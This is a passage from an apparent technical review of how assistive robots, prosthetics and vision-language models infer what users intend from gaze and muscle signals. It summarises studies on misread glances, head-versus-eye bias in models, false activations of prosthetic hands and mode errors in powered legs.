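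Twelve people compared it with direct control and with two other recent systems, CASPER and SAPS. CASPER guesses the task using a model that takes images and text, and takes over completely once the guess is confirmed. Users complained that it kept interrupting them with wrong predictions, and they lost time overriding it. SAPS blends the user's commands with those of a pretrained robot-control model. Users told SAPS their goal out loud, so it didn't have to infer anything, but they still said it often resisted them. Eight of the twelve ranked SAPS last.

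Eleven of the twelve users preferred Fu and colleagues' system. On tasks for which it had no prepared skills, users had to do everything themselves the first time, but by the third attempt all of them succeeded within the 90-second limit. SAPS users succeeded about two thirds of the time. Total completion times were similar to those of direct control, but users gained time with their hands off the joystick, which could matter a good deal to someone who tires easily. The study could not test whether it does, because none of the twelve was recruited for having a disability.

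## Assistive arms that act on where a person looks

Many people who lack the hand control for a joystick and the neck mobility for a head array can still move their eyes, so gaze is an obvious input for an assistive arm. In *Eye-Hand Behavior in Human-Robot Shared Manipulation*, Aronson, Santini and colleagues (2018) summarise psychological findings that, in ordinary hand movements, the eyes usually reach an object before the hand starts to move and jump to the next object before the hand arrives at the current one. People also rarely look at things unrelated to the task. If all this held when people controlled robot arms, the arm could simply go wherever the person looked.

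The assumption that people look at what they want holds only partly. People also look around to search, plan and avoid knocking things over, and when they control a robot, they watch it too. Aronson and colleagues tracked the eyes of people who used a joystick-controlled arm to spear bites of food. The users watched the gripper while they moved it from place to place, though not while they rotated it. These glances help the user check whether the arm is moving as intended, but they reveal little about which bite the user wants.

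Only 36% of the trials met the researchers' standard for gaze data. Eyelashes, makeup and slipping glasses can spoil the signal.

### The Midas touch

The classic name for this problem, the "Midas Touch", comes from Robert Jacob of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who was trying to control an ordinary computer with his eyes. In *The Use of Eye Movements in Human-Computer Interaction Techniques*, Jacob (1991) writes that it is empowering at first to look at what you want and have it happen, but soon every look sets off another command and the user can't look anywhere safely. The name refers to the king whose touch turned everything to gold, even his food.

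Part of the difficulty is noise, which software can reduce. The eye rests on a spot for roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds (a fixation) and then jumps to the next. Even during a fixation, it jitters by up to about a degree. Jacob's program reported a fixation once the gaze had stayed within about half a degree for 100 milliseconds, and it ignored blinks. The program reduced three seconds of erratic data to about six fixations, which matched what the user thought he had been doing.

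Even a perfect list of fixations doesn't show which ones the user meant as commands. Jacob thought no general method could tell looking from commanding, and settled for techniques that work in specific cases. The most common technique today is to set a dwell time, so that the system acts only if the gaze stays put for longer than a normal glance. A long dwell time makes the user stare, but shortening it makes the system act on more stray looks.

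In *Gaze-based, Context-aware Robotic System for Assisted Reaching and Grasping*, Shafti, Orlov and Faisal (2018) tried a different rule, in which a robot moved the user's own arm only after the user looked at the right-hand side of an object for 15 gaze readings in a row. Users could look at the rest of the object without triggering a movement. Every reach in the test succeeded, although users had up to three attempts at the first one. The failures occurred in grasping, pouring and putting down the cup. The five testers, all healthy men, still disagreed about whether the system was unpredictable. Shafti and colleagues suspect that they disagreed because the robot didn't signal when it was about to move.

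This rule avoids guessing by making the user learn a code. A robot that responds to natural looking has to guess.

### One request, from glasses to grasp

*Intent at a Glance* (Tay, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at the harder version, a system called GAMMA (Gaze Assisted Manipulation for Modular Autonomy) built at the University of California, Los Angeles. GAMMA uses a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text, to work out what a look means. For example, a user who wants the robot to move a potted plant from under a lamp to a tray looks at the plant and then at the tray.

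The user wears smart glasses that film the eyes and estimate where the gaze falls in the image from a forward-facing camera. Estimating gaze this way is much easier than from a photograph of someone's face, but single readings are noisy. A perception error occurs if the user looks at a plant and the glasses register a lamp.

GAMMA then detects fixations, which it defines as a gaze that stays within 15 pixels for at least two seconds. This threshold is several times longer than a natural fixation, so it filters out most casual glances. But a user who keeps glancing back and forth may never trigger the system, while one who stares at the lamp and wonders whether the plant will clear it may trigger it by accident. In the second case, the system wrongly treats a long look as a request, even though the glasses have tracked the gaze correctly.

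The robot views the table through its own cameras, so the gaze point has to be mapped from the glasses' image to the robot's. Printed markers on the table show how the two views relate. But a point in the glasses' image corresponds to a line of sight, and the object the user is looking at could be anywhere along it. GAMMA projects the robot's depth measurements into the glasses' image and picks the one nearest the gaze point. When a leaf and the wall behind it land in almost the same place, it can pick the wall. Tay and colleagues reduce the problem by asking users to stay close to the robot's camera, which may be awkward for someone in a wheelchair.

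Another program divides the image into objects and finds the one nearest to the gaze point within a set margin. The margin lets the program find the plant when the person's gaze lands just off it, but it can also lead the program to pick the wrong plant if two stand side by side.

Next, the VLM receives the robot's image with numbered dots where the user looked. It is prompted to identify the objects near the dots and then infer what the user would want done with them. This step can put the actions in a different order from the looks. If someone looks at a glass of milk and then at a microwave, the robot has to open the microwave before it picks up the milk. However, the VLM treats both looks as part of one request, so it can misread a look at an obstacle as a look at a destination. It can also choose only from a limited set of actions.

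Finally, a grasp-prediction program proposes nine ways to hold the plant, and a VLM picks one that should avoid hitting the lamp. If this fails, the plant may end up on the floor even though the robot understood the request.

### How often GAMMA gets the intention right

Tay and colleagues tested the interpretation step with five VLMs from 2024 and 2025. Google's Gemini Pro, apparently the 2.5 version from 2025, did best overall. It correctly identified the intention in 94% of 30 laboratory scenes and 73% of 45 everyday scenes from a public collection of robot recordings. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, matched it on the everyday scenes but scored only 78% on the laboratory ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, scored 75% on the laboratory scenes and 37% on the everyday ones. Newer models may well do better.

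The everyday test was also easier than real life. The VLM chose from ten written instructions that always included the right goal, and the researchers had themselves marked the gaze points on the images. The 73% therefore measures how well the VLM interpreted gaze points that had already been located, and doesn't account for errors in tracking a live user's eyes.

Choosing a grasp was harder. Working from still images, Gemini Pro picked a suitable one in 60% of 15 test scenes. If the two kinds of error were independent, an arm that was right about the intention 94% of the time and about the grasp 60% of the time would get both right in only 56% of its attempts. In most of the failures, the arm would have understood the user but chosen a bad grasp, so better intent inference would fix very few of them.

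Six students then used GAMMA on four tasks and compared it with a gaze panel, a screen of virtual buttons for moving the arm and gripper. With the panel, the arm moved only while the user looked at a button. GAMMA took less than half as much of the user's time and caused less frustration. Four of the six still preferred the panel, partly because it gave them more direct control.

This result reflects more than the quality of gaze-based intent inference. GAMMA's grasps were unreliable, and users often had to try again after a wrong prediction, whereas with the panel they could correct errors by steering. All six participants were healthy, and Tay and colleagues cite earlier research in which people without substantial mobility impairments often favoured systems that left them more control. Someone who tires after a few minutes of steering with their eyes might choose differently.

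Before the comparison, the researchers had recorded how each participant naturally used their eyes to communicate a request. GAMMA's fixation rule suited five of them. The sixth also looked at the robot, probably to monitor or coordinate what it was doing. Six participants provide little evidence of how common this is, but the 2018 recordings suggest that other people do it too.

People who know that an arm follows their eyes may also move their eyes differently. *ASHA* (2022) describes users who guided an arm on a screen towards a bottle. Some looked straight at the bottle, and others looked at far corners of the screen to indicate their target. Five exaggerated their gaze when the arm went the wrong way, as if to pull it back. A robot that took those looks literally would aim for an empty part of the scene.

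### Small and crowded objects

Modern eye trackers are accurate enough to make the problem seem solved. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2026) used glasses with a stated error of 0.6 degrees, or about 9 millimetres at the robot arm's full reach of 89 centimetres. Jacob's tracker could easily be off by two degrees, or about 3 centimetres at the same distance.

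In the test, 24 participants without disabilities chose objects by looking at them, and an experimenter who watched their gaze secretly started the robot (a "Wizard of Oz" study). The recorded gaze missed some of the objects, although all were larger than 9 millimetres. Participants chose the bottle and a piece of food 11 times each, and their recorded gaze never missed the bottle but missed the food seven times. A fork with a handle less than a centimetre wide was also difficult. The researchers estimate that a dwell time of half a second would have registered about 70% of the selections.

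The food was hard to hit partly because it lay closest to the user. People turned their heads towards objects on the left or right but moved only their eyes to look at objects below them. The glasses are less accurate near the edge of their field of view. Someone who can't turn their head would presumably have this trouble in every direction.

Crowded objects make it harder to tell which one a person is looking at. Object-recognition software often draws a rectangle around each object it finds. Rectangles make a thin fork easier to select by looking, but they overlap when objects are close together, so one look can select two objects. Exact outlines overlap less but make the fork hard to select again. The study's hidden experimenter could use common sense in these cases. One participant remarked that the system had recognised the fork well even though they had glanced at the bottle, but the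 experimenter had made that judgement.

Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven (2026), in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms*, tried to avoid both problems by sticking pictograms on the objects. Looking at a "drink" symbol on a cup specifies both the object and the task. The symbol is also smaller than the cup, so the user is less likely to look at it by accident. The software then has to find the same cup through the robot's camera. It compares visual details in the eye tracker's image and the robot's image, and sends an instruction only if the type of object also matches.

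The paper reports correct interpretation in up to 97.9% of measurements. In the basic test the figure was 97.1%, but this covers only the 34 of 74 selections after which the system sent an instruction. The researchers consider sending no instruction better than sending a wrong one, and a repeat takes only about a quarter of a second to process. However, the tester looked at a bottle, a cup and a fork in turn, and 26 of the 34 instructions were for the bottle. A person who wanted the cup might have had to look at it for some time before the system responded.

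The 97.9% comes from a different test, in which the user faced away from the robot's scene and looked at other objects. The system should have sent nothing, but it sent an instruction 45 times out of 95. Those instructions were presumably "correct" in the sense that they named the right kind of object. With a working arm attached, a glance at a friend's cup could have made the robot reach for the user's own. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues later made the matching rule stricter. The only tester was a member of their team, and no robot moved in any of the tests.

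### Checking before the arm moves

A simple defence against a misread look is to check with the user before acting on it. Neither of these two systems fully does this. A planned change to the system in the Wizard-of-Oz study would let users step in before the robot starts on a wrong task. Participants had reason to want this, since one feared setting off the wrong action by looking at the wrong object, and others didn't know whether the robot would stop if they looked away. The pictogram system plays one sound when it registers a symbol and another when it sends the instruction, so the user knows that something has been selected, but it doesn't ask the user to confirm that the selection was right.

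If errors and questions are weighed as in the earlier cup-and-bottle example, a robot should ask when its chance of error is above 20%. GAMMA's best VLM was wrong in 27% of everyday scenes, so a robot relying on it should ask every time unless it can tell its good guesses from its bad ones.

A robot can check with a person without asking a question, by showing what it is about to do and giving them time to change it. In *Design and Implementation of a Human-Robot Joint Action Framework using Augmented Reality*, Chan, Crouch and colleagues (2022) had 37 students and a robot clear blocks from a table together. Through a headset, the students saw the robot's next block highlighted in yellow for three seconds, after which it turned red and the robot reached for it. While the block was yellow, a student could claim it by taking it or by looking at it for 0.8 seconds, and the robot would choose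 another.

Conflicts, in which a student took a block the robot had already committed to, averaged 0.49 per trial with neither the display nor gaze tracking, and 0.05 with both. The display alone reduced the average to 0.16 and gaze tracking alone only to 0.38, so showing people the robot's plan helped more than tracking their gaze. The task took about three minutes in every condition. Misreading a student's gaze did little harm here because the robot only left a block for later.

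Explicit confirmation doesn't have to make gaze control slow, either. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), people in a virtual-reality simulation chose a target with their eyes, confirmed it, and left the arm to do the rest. They finished much sooner than with a joystick and found the work less demanding. They placed objects more precisely with the joystick because they could keep adjusting the arm to the end, whereas confirming a target established what they wanted but didn't let them correct a poor placement.

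### Gaze combined with a joystick

People who can still use a joystick could let the robot read both signals. Whether this helps depends on what the joystick already reveals, and Aronson and Admoni (2022), in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, worked this out for two possible goals. They assume the noisily rational user described earlier, with $\beta = 1$, and a robot that uses hindsight optimisation. Regret is how much worse the robot's action is than the best action for the user's real goal. Once the choice of action matters enough, the expected regret obeys

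$$E[\text{regret}] \le \frac{R_{\max}}{1 + \dfrac{e^{R_{\min}}}{|A| - 1}}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the regret of the worst action, $R_{\min}$ is the regret of the second-best, and $|A|$ is the number of actions. With six actions, the bound is 40% of $R_{\max}$ when $R_{\min}$ is 2, and about 3% when $R_{\min}$ is 5. The worse a mistake would be, the more likely the user is to give the command that prevents it. Such a user's commands give the robot the information it needs when it needs it, so gaze adds little information.

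The argument fails if the controls prevent the user from giving that command. Like the head array, many joysticks move the arm in only one or two directions at a time, so the user can end up pushing forward for either of two cups, even when the best movement would be diagonal. The robot might be able to infer from the user's glance which cup they want.

Aronson and Admoni tested this with 12 people, who used a joystick at home to control a real arm in the laboratory over a video link. The arm's assistance relied on the joystick, on gaze, or on both. For the combined version, the robot multiplied the two probabilities for each cup and rescaled the results to add up to one:

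$$P(g \mid \text{gaze}, \text{joystick}) = \frac{P(g \mid \text{gaze})\,P(g \mid \text{joystick})}{\sum_{g'} P(g' \mid \text{gaze})\,P(g' \mid \text{joystick})}$$

This gives a confident mistake a lot of weight. If the gaze predictor gives the wrong cup a 99% probability, the joystick predictor has to give the right one 99% just to bring the robot back to even odds. The gaze predictor's confidence was usually either low or close to 100%, since it tended to jump that high at the first look at a cup.

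In 21 of the 47 combined trials (45%), gaze yielded a prediction within the first 20 seconds, earlier than the joystick usually revealed anything. These trials were shorter than those with the joystick alone (p < 0.008) and took less joystick effort (p < 0.02). This comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of gaze, because people who looked at their cup early might have done better anyway. Across all trials, adding gaze did not improve on the joystick alone.

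Gaze alone was the slowest of the three. In 33 of the 95 trials that used gaze (35%), people never looked at their goal. They may have remembered where it was or seen it out of the corner of their eye. In those trials, the robot stopped helping once the paths to the two cups diverged.

A wrong prediction was worse than none. If the user glanced at the wrong cup, the arm headed for it. The user then watched the gripper and the wrong cup to avoid a collision, and the robot took those looks as more evidence that they wanted it. Pushing the joystick fully the other way didn't help, because in this condition the robot ignored the joystick when it inferred the goal. One participant said it was "like trying to hold onto a slimy eel". Some participants gave up and changed their goal to suit the robot, so a log that recorded only whether users got the cup they were aiming for could count this as a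 success.

The previous year, Aronson, AlMutlak and Admoni (2021), in *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, had found that gaze predicted goals better than the control input did. The two results are compatible because a prediction that moves the arm changes where the person looks next, unlike one that is only scored for accuracy. Eight of the 12 participants in the 2022 study also didn't notice in any condition that the robot was responding to their eyes, so they had no reason to look away from the wrong cup.

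Aronson and Admoni suggest using gaze for an early guess and dropping it as soon as the joystick distinguishes between the goals. This would break the loop for people who can use a joystick, but not for those who can control the arm only with their eyes. Monitoring glances might help these users if the robot could recognise that the glances were for monitoring. In *Eye gaze for assistive manipulation*, Aronson and Admoni (2020) proposed that a robot could use gaze to detect when the user thinks something is going wrong, and then avoid risky movements. For example, the arm would slow down if the user gave the wrong cup a worried look.

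## Vision-language models that mistake head direction for gaze

If the user wears no eye tracker, a robot has to judge their gaze from its own camera images. One simple way is to show a VLM an image and ask what the person is looking at. If the person faces a cup but looks sideways at a pill bottle, a model that relies on head direction will wrongly report that they are looking at the cup.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested for this mistake in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*. They first posted the study in June 2025 and later revised it to include OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

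### Setting the head against the eyes

An ordinary accuracy score can't show whether a model uses head direction or the eyes, because people usually turn their heads towards what they are looking at. A model that ignores the eyes will therefore often be right.

Zhang and colleagues took 1,360 photographs of a man at a table with two to four objects, looking at one of them. In some he held his head however he liked, and in others he faced the object he was looking at. The rest were taken in series in which he kept his head pointed at one object and moved only his eyes to the others. A model that relies on the eyes should change its answer within a series, while one that relies on the head should keep naming the same object. Lighting, background and the choice of objects stay the same within a series, so they can't explain the result.

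The researchers tested each model on every photograph with 16 wordings of the question, and the model selected its answer from a list of the objects. The researchers registered their design and analysis plan in advance, so they had less room to pick favourable tests afterwards.

### How the models scored

In a preliminary round with 900 other photographs, 59 people named the right object 89% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 42% of the time, and 94 of the 111 VLMs did not do significantly better.

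The table shows the main study's results for photographs in which the man held his head naturally. It includes GazeLLE, a vision model trained specifically to locate what people are looking at, and Moondream2, a small VLM with a built-in gaze function.

| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (preliminary photographs) | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GazeLLE | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| Moondream2 | 78% | 58% | 41% |
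| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The human scores come from the earlier photographs, which the researchers consider about equally hard. GazeLLE and Moondream2 match people on GazeFollow, a standard test made of everyday photographs from the internet. Their much lower scores here suggest that they do well on everyday photographs by using cues other than the eyes.

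In the controlled photographs, the man's head direction affected GPT-5.2's answers. The model was right 45% of the time when he faced the object he was looking at, and 28% when he faced a different one. When only his eyes moved, it gave the same answer across the whole series 58% of the time, compared with about 20% by chance. With three or four objects on the table, among answers that named either the object he faced or the one he looked at, 62% named the object he faced when the objects were far apart, and 52% when they were close together.

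A model can prefer the head and still use the eyes, so Zhang and colleagues also checked whether answers drifted away from the faced object as the man looked further from it. A model that gives the eyes any weight should show this drift. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-30B showed none. GPT-5.2 showed a little when the objects were widely spaced (p = 0.028), but the effect fell just short of significance across all spacings (p = 0.054). The researchers class both models as relying on the head alone, but for GPT-5.2 it is safer to conclude that the eyes had very little influence. The older GPT-4o did respond to the eyes, although the head still dominated.

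Head bias also explains only some of the errors. GPT-5.2 was right on fewer than half of the photographs in which the head pointed straight at the answer, so it is poor at estimating head direction too. The study has no human scores for the photographs in which the head and eyes point in different directions, and people might also find those harder.

### Looking for the cause

Low resolution does not seem to explain the models' errors, even though eyes take up little of a picture. People did well with images of the same size, 448 pixels square, and larger images did not improve GPT-5.2's score. On a sample of 100 photographs, it scored 39% at 448 pixels square, 34% at twice the width and height, and 39% at a size slightly larger than that.

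Trouble naming the objects doesn't explain the gap either. Another VLM, asked to locate named objects in the photographs, was wrong only 25 times in 8,000. Listing the objects from left to right in the question raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by just 2 percentage points.

Explaining the task also didn't help much. Some prompts told the model to find the face, then the eyes, and then follow the line of sight, but only one model improved significantly, by 0.8 points. However, every prompt also told the model that it didn't need to report intermediate reasoning. In *Eyes on VLM*, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026) let a smaller Qwen model write out its analysis before marking where a person was looking. Its average directional error fell from 48.5 to 36.2 degrees, and to 30.7 when the instructions included two worked examples. Written reasoning can therefore help a model locate a gaze target,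 though this test didn't check whether the model was using the eyes.

Model size and release date barely predicted scores in the preliminary round. Most of the 111 models scored near chance, so there was little variation to predict. Results from newer models have since weakened the finding about release dates.

That leaves the training data, which Zhang and colleagues consider the most likely main cause. They suspect that VLMs learn from few pictures with clearly visible eyes, and that the head and eyes point the same way in most of those.

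The best evidence that training data can produce this bias comes from specialised gaze estimators. In *Gaze4HRI*, Sezer, Küçük and colleagues (2026) filmed 52 people with a camera on a robot arm. In one experiment, participants held their heads still and looked at various points on a table. The error of one estimator, MCGaze, grew by 0.99 degrees for each extra degree between head and gaze, about what one would expect if it estimated head direction instead of gaze.

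Another estimator, GazeTR, allows a cleaner comparison because the researchers tested the same design with two sets of training data. When it was trained on Gaze360, a collection of everyday videos, its error grew by 0.38 degrees for each degree of mismatch. When it was trained on ETH-X-Gaze, which the researchers credit with covering the full range of combinations of head and gaze direction, its error did not grow with the mismatch. The mismatch barely affected a third design, PureGaze, with either training set. Training data can therefore cause a head bias, but some designs resist it even when trained on Gaze360.

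### What fine-tuning fixes

If the training data cause the error, better data should reduce it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GazeLLE, training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. They used 70% of the 2,260 photographs from both rounds for training and kept 20% for the final test. Accuracy rose from 15.65% to 34.15% when the man's head and eyes pointed in different directions, and from 65% to 77% when he held his head naturally.

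GazeLLE's original accuracy of 15.65% is worse than guessing because it consistently chose objects based on head direction instead of gaze. Fine-tuning reduced this error, so this kind of model can learn to rely less on the head without a new architecture. But the fine-tuned model was still wrong about two times in three. It reached about 98% accuracy on its training photographs, so much of what it learned did not carry over to new ones. Even the test photographs weren't very new, because the random split could put two pictures from the same series, identical except for the eyes, into training and testing.

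The experiment doesn't show why VLMs have the bias, because GazeLLE is a specialised gaze model, not a VLM, and because further training can compensate for a fault regardless of its cause.

Fine-tuning has produced much larger gains on everyday pictures. *VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) turned an existing gaze collection into 489,000 questions and answers about 124,000 photographs. In one task, the model has to choose which of eight directions a person is looking in. On a sample of the test questions, GPT-5 was right 43.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 57.5%, while a small Qwen model fine-tuned on the collection reached 85.2%. On the full test, fine-tuning raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 33% to 86%.

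These figures show that a VLM can learn to answer such questions much better. But VL4Gaze doesn't separate eye direction from head direction, so the model may not have learned to read eyes. It could have improved just as much by getting better at judging head direction alone, and it would then still send a robot to the cup when the user was facing the cup but looking sideways at the pills.

Fine-tuning can also leave other shortcuts in place. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Gaze Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models for Gaze Following*, found that GazeLLE tends to pick objects that look important in the scene, sometimes in the opposite direction from the person's gaze. They used a VLM to mark the places where someone in each scene would plausibly look. GazeLLE's average error in direction was 11 degrees when the real target was in one of those places and 21 degrees when it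 wasn't. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed the 21-degree error, but a training method that penalised guesses outside the person's line of sight reduced it to 18. This shortcut would cause trouble for an assistive robot whenever someone wants an object that doesn't stand out.

### Models from 2026

General-purpose VLMs have improved, though unevenly. *LookAnything* (Tang, Zhou et al., November 2026) compared 33 of them on a new set of gaze questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct one of four directions 57.5% of the time, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.4%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash 78.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.3%. The researchers' own gaze-trained model, small enough to run on modest hardware, scored 86.3%.

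Other tests suggest that performance depends heavily on the task. Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates of gaze direction were off by 16.4 degrees on average and GPT-5.4 Thinking's by 22.4, compared with 11.0 for a specialised model. *ActionLens* (Faure, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed models short film clips with two people marked and asked which of them, if either, was watching someone. People were right 89.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 47.2% and Gemini 3 Flash 33.2%. Guessing at random would score 25%.

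None of these benchmarks contrasts head direction with eye direction as Zhang and colleagues did, and the strongest models they tested already have successors. The newer Gemini models are clearly better at judging where people look in everyday pictures, but it is still unknown whether they do so by reading the eyes.

### Why more photographs may not help

A robot isn't limited to one picture, and it might seem that a few more would correct a bad reading. That works for random errors, which scatter around the truth. It doesn't work for systematic errors, which lean the same way each time. Suppose a robot averages $n$ readings of a person's gaze direction. Each has the same bias $b$ and an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected squared error of the average is

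$$E[\text{error}^2] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With a bias of 20 degrees and a random error of 15, a single reading has a root-mean-square error of 25 degrees. Averaging 16 readings reduces that to 20.3, and averaging more cannot bring it below 20.

Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues saw a similar levelling off when they averaged a fine-tuned Qwen model's repeated answers about the same photograph. The error in direction fell from 15.1 degrees with one answer to 13.0 with four, but only to 12.6 with 16. Video may not solve the problem either. Faure and colleagues tested three models with different numbers of frames, and across the whole benchmark the models gained little beyond 8 to 16 frames.

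If the person keeps facing the cup while looking at the pill bottle, a model that infers gaze from head direction will make the same mistake in every photograph. An agent that treats each photograph as independent evidence will become more confident with each one that the person is looking at the cup, as it did in the earlier example when it counted one glance three times.

Telling the agent how often its recogniser errs only partly solves the problem, because the error rate depends on whether the person's head and eyes point the same way. GPT-5.2 was wrong 55% of the time when they did and 72% when they didn't. An agent that assumed a single rate in between would trust the model too little in the first case and too much in the second. It would do better to treat the model's answer as weak evidence of where the head is pointing and get evidence about the eyes from another source. A worn tracker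 like GAMMA's measures them directly, or the agent can avoid the problem by asking the user.

It is unclear how often this would matter in a home. Zhang and colleagues think small mismatches between head and eye direction are common, since moving the eyes takes less effort than turning the head, but they have no data on how common. Their scenes were deliberately artificial, the main study used only one actor, and no robot acted on the answers. Tang and colleagues ran their model on a humanoid robot, where it marked what people in shopping scenes were looking at, but they give no error rate for that demonstration.

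The people who most need an assistive arm may be the worst served. When someone can move their eyes but not their head, almost every look to the side produces the mismatch between head direction and gaze that misled these models. Gaze toward objects on a lap or wheelchair tray is also harder to estimate, because the eyelids cover more of the eye when a person looks down. The most accurate estimator that Sezer and colleagues tested was off by about 7 degrees for the far row of targets on the table and 15 degrees for the row nearest the person.

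## Gestures, muscle signals and remarks taken for the wrong command

People can also command a machine with their muscles, without a camera. A contracting muscle produces a small voltage that electrodes on the skin can record. Someone who has lost a hand often still has the forearm muscles that used to move it, and a myoelectric prosthesis uses signals from these muscles to drive a motorised hand.

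### From muscle to command

The simplest of these hands have two electrodes, one over the muscles that bend the wrist and one over those that straighten it. Tensing one group closes the hand, and tensing the other opens it. Systems with more movements use pattern recognition. *On-Demand Myoelectric Control Using Wake Gestures to Eliminate False Activations* (Eddy, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical one, built on an armband with eight sensors. The software cuts the signals into overlapping 200-millisecond windows and reduces each window to a few numbers, such as the signal's average strength and how often it crosses zero. Ten times a second, a classifier trained on the wearer's own gestures picks the gesture that best fits those numbers.

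Classifiers that identify grasps from muscle signals work well in the laboratory. *Causes of Performance Degradation in Non-invasive Electromyographic Pattern Recognition* (Kyranou, Vijayakumar and Erden, 2018) reviews classifiers that distinguished four to 53 grasps, often with more than 90% accuracy. But laboratory tests usually keep the arm in one position and the electrodes in one place, and let people rest between attempts, which doesn't happen in everyday life.

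Moving the arm shifts the muscles under the electrodes. It also uses other muscles to hold the arm up, and *Current Trends and Confounding Factors in Myoelectric Control*, a 2020 review, notes that some of these lie where the electrodes record. Sweat changes how well the skin conducts. Taking the prosthesis off and putting it back on can move the electrodes by up to about a centimetre.

Fatigue is a more difficult problem because a tired muscle gives a stronger signal, as does a muscle that is squeezed harder. Software can tell the two apart by frequency, which falls with fatigue and rises with deliberate force. Even so, in one test that Kyranou and colleagues review, the most stable set of signal measurements gave about 86% accuracy when the classifier was trained on rested muscles and tested on tired ones.

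These are all perception errors, because the wearer makes the right contraction but the recording no longer looks like the training examples. Improving accuracy on recorded data may not help much, because Kyranou and colleagues cite several studies that found no direct link between that accuracy and performance in live use.

### Wrong, missed and unwanted commands

Suppose someone with a prosthetic hand is holding a cup of coffee. If they try to tighten their grip and the hand opens, the device has carried out the wrong command. If they try to put the cup down and the hand stays shut, it has missed a command. If they only raise their arm to drink and the hand opens, it has acted on a command they never gave. This last error is the muscle-signal version of the Midas touch, and *A Framework and Call to Action for the Future Development* (2023) lists spilled hot drinks and broken eggs among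 its consequences.

Chadwell, Kenney and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing unpredictability may be the key to improving performance*, measured these errors in 20 people with prescribed muscle-controlled prosthetic hands. When a light came on, participants had to open or close the hand within a second while holding their arm 45 degrees above or below the horizontal. With the electrodes bandaged firmly to the arm and the prosthetic hand lying on a table, 769 of 800 attempts succeeded (96%). When participants used their own sockets, 693 of 800 succeeded (87%). With the arm pointing down, one person could close the prosthetic hand only by pressing the socket against their arm with their other hand.

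Participants then moved the arm up and down while trying not to operate the hand. The hand moved anyway in 11 of 480 arm movements with the bandaged electrodes (2%) and in 56 of 480 with the socket (12%). The socket may not account for all of this difference, because half the socket trials also added a 500-gram weight to the hand.

The unwanted movements seem to matter a great deal. People who had more of them were slower at picking up a cylinder and putting it into a tube (a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match), and they succeeded less often. Skill at controlling muscle signals in an on-screen game predicted very little. Chadwell and colleagues ran many comparisons and call the analysis exploratory, so some of the correlations could be due to chance. If the pattern holds, a better-fitting socket may help some users more than extra practice would.

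A prosthesis wearer tends to use those muscles mainly for the prosthesis, but an armband on a healthy arm also picks up signals from everything else the hand does. Eddy and colleagues recorded 20 people as they walked, wrote, typed, used a phone and drove in a simulator. The classifier could output four gestures or rest, and more often than not it classified their ordinary activity as one of the gestures. Walking was the exception, since it doesn't involve the hands.

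The usual remedy is to ignore the classifier's low-confidence readings, but here that worked only slightly better than guessing, probably because typing isn't one of the classifier's options, so it can assign high confidence to a wrong one. The same problem can arise when a robot's list of possible goals omits the person's actual goal.

Eddy and colleagues instead kept the armband asleep until the wearer snapped their fingers. Each person recorded 20 snaps. The software compared every new second of muscle activity with those recordings, allowing for small differences in speed, and registered a snap if the average difference was below a threshold. The researchers set each person's threshold so that a minute of mock everyday activity would not wake the armband.

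The system correctly ignored more than 99.9% of everyday muscle activity. But the software checked for a snap 20 times a second, so an error rate of 0.1% would allow about 24 false alarms over the 20 minutes of activity each person recorded. The count per person is more informative, and 18 of the 20 people had no false alarms.

Reducing accidental commands meant missing some intended ones. The armband recognised 81% of snaps when people stopped to steer a small robot, and 75% when they dismissed an alarm in the middle of something else. These figures exclude two people, one whose snaps it missed 141 times and one who had seven false activations. Most participants thought this was a good trade because repeating a snap is easier than undoing an action, although several misses in a row annoyed them. Once awake, the armband is as easy to set off by accident as before, so the user has to remember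 to put it back to sleep.

### When a powered leg picks the wrong mode

A prosthetic leg has to hold its wearer up, so misreading them can be more dangerous. A powered knee has separate modes for level ground, slopes and so on, and a recogniser chooses between them using muscle signals, mechanical sensors or both. In many designs the motor imitates a damped spring:

$$\tau = k\,(\theta_0 - \theta) - b\,\dot\theta$$

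Here $\tau$ is the turning force at the knee, $\theta$ is the knee's angle and $\dot\theta$ is how fast that angle is changing. The stiffness $k$, the damping $b$ and the resting angle $\theta_0$ depend on the mode and on the phase of the step. If the recogniser picks the wrong mode, the knee briefly supports the wearer with settings meant for a different one.

NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* (2014) describes an experiment on how recognition errors in a powered prosthetic leg affect the wearer. Fan Zhang, Ming Liu and Helen Huang tested two above-knee amputees and five able-bodied people, all wearing a powered leg. They deliberately introduced four types of error, varying how long each lasted and when in the step it occurred. They measured the wearers' balance and asked how stable they felt.

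People absorbed many of the errors, and didn't even notice some of them. These were mostly brief or came while the leg was off the ground. Errors that lasted longer, or that struck while the leg was bearing weight, were more noticeable. The worst ones also produced a large change in the mechanical work done at the knee:

$$W = \int \tau\,\dot\theta\;dt$$

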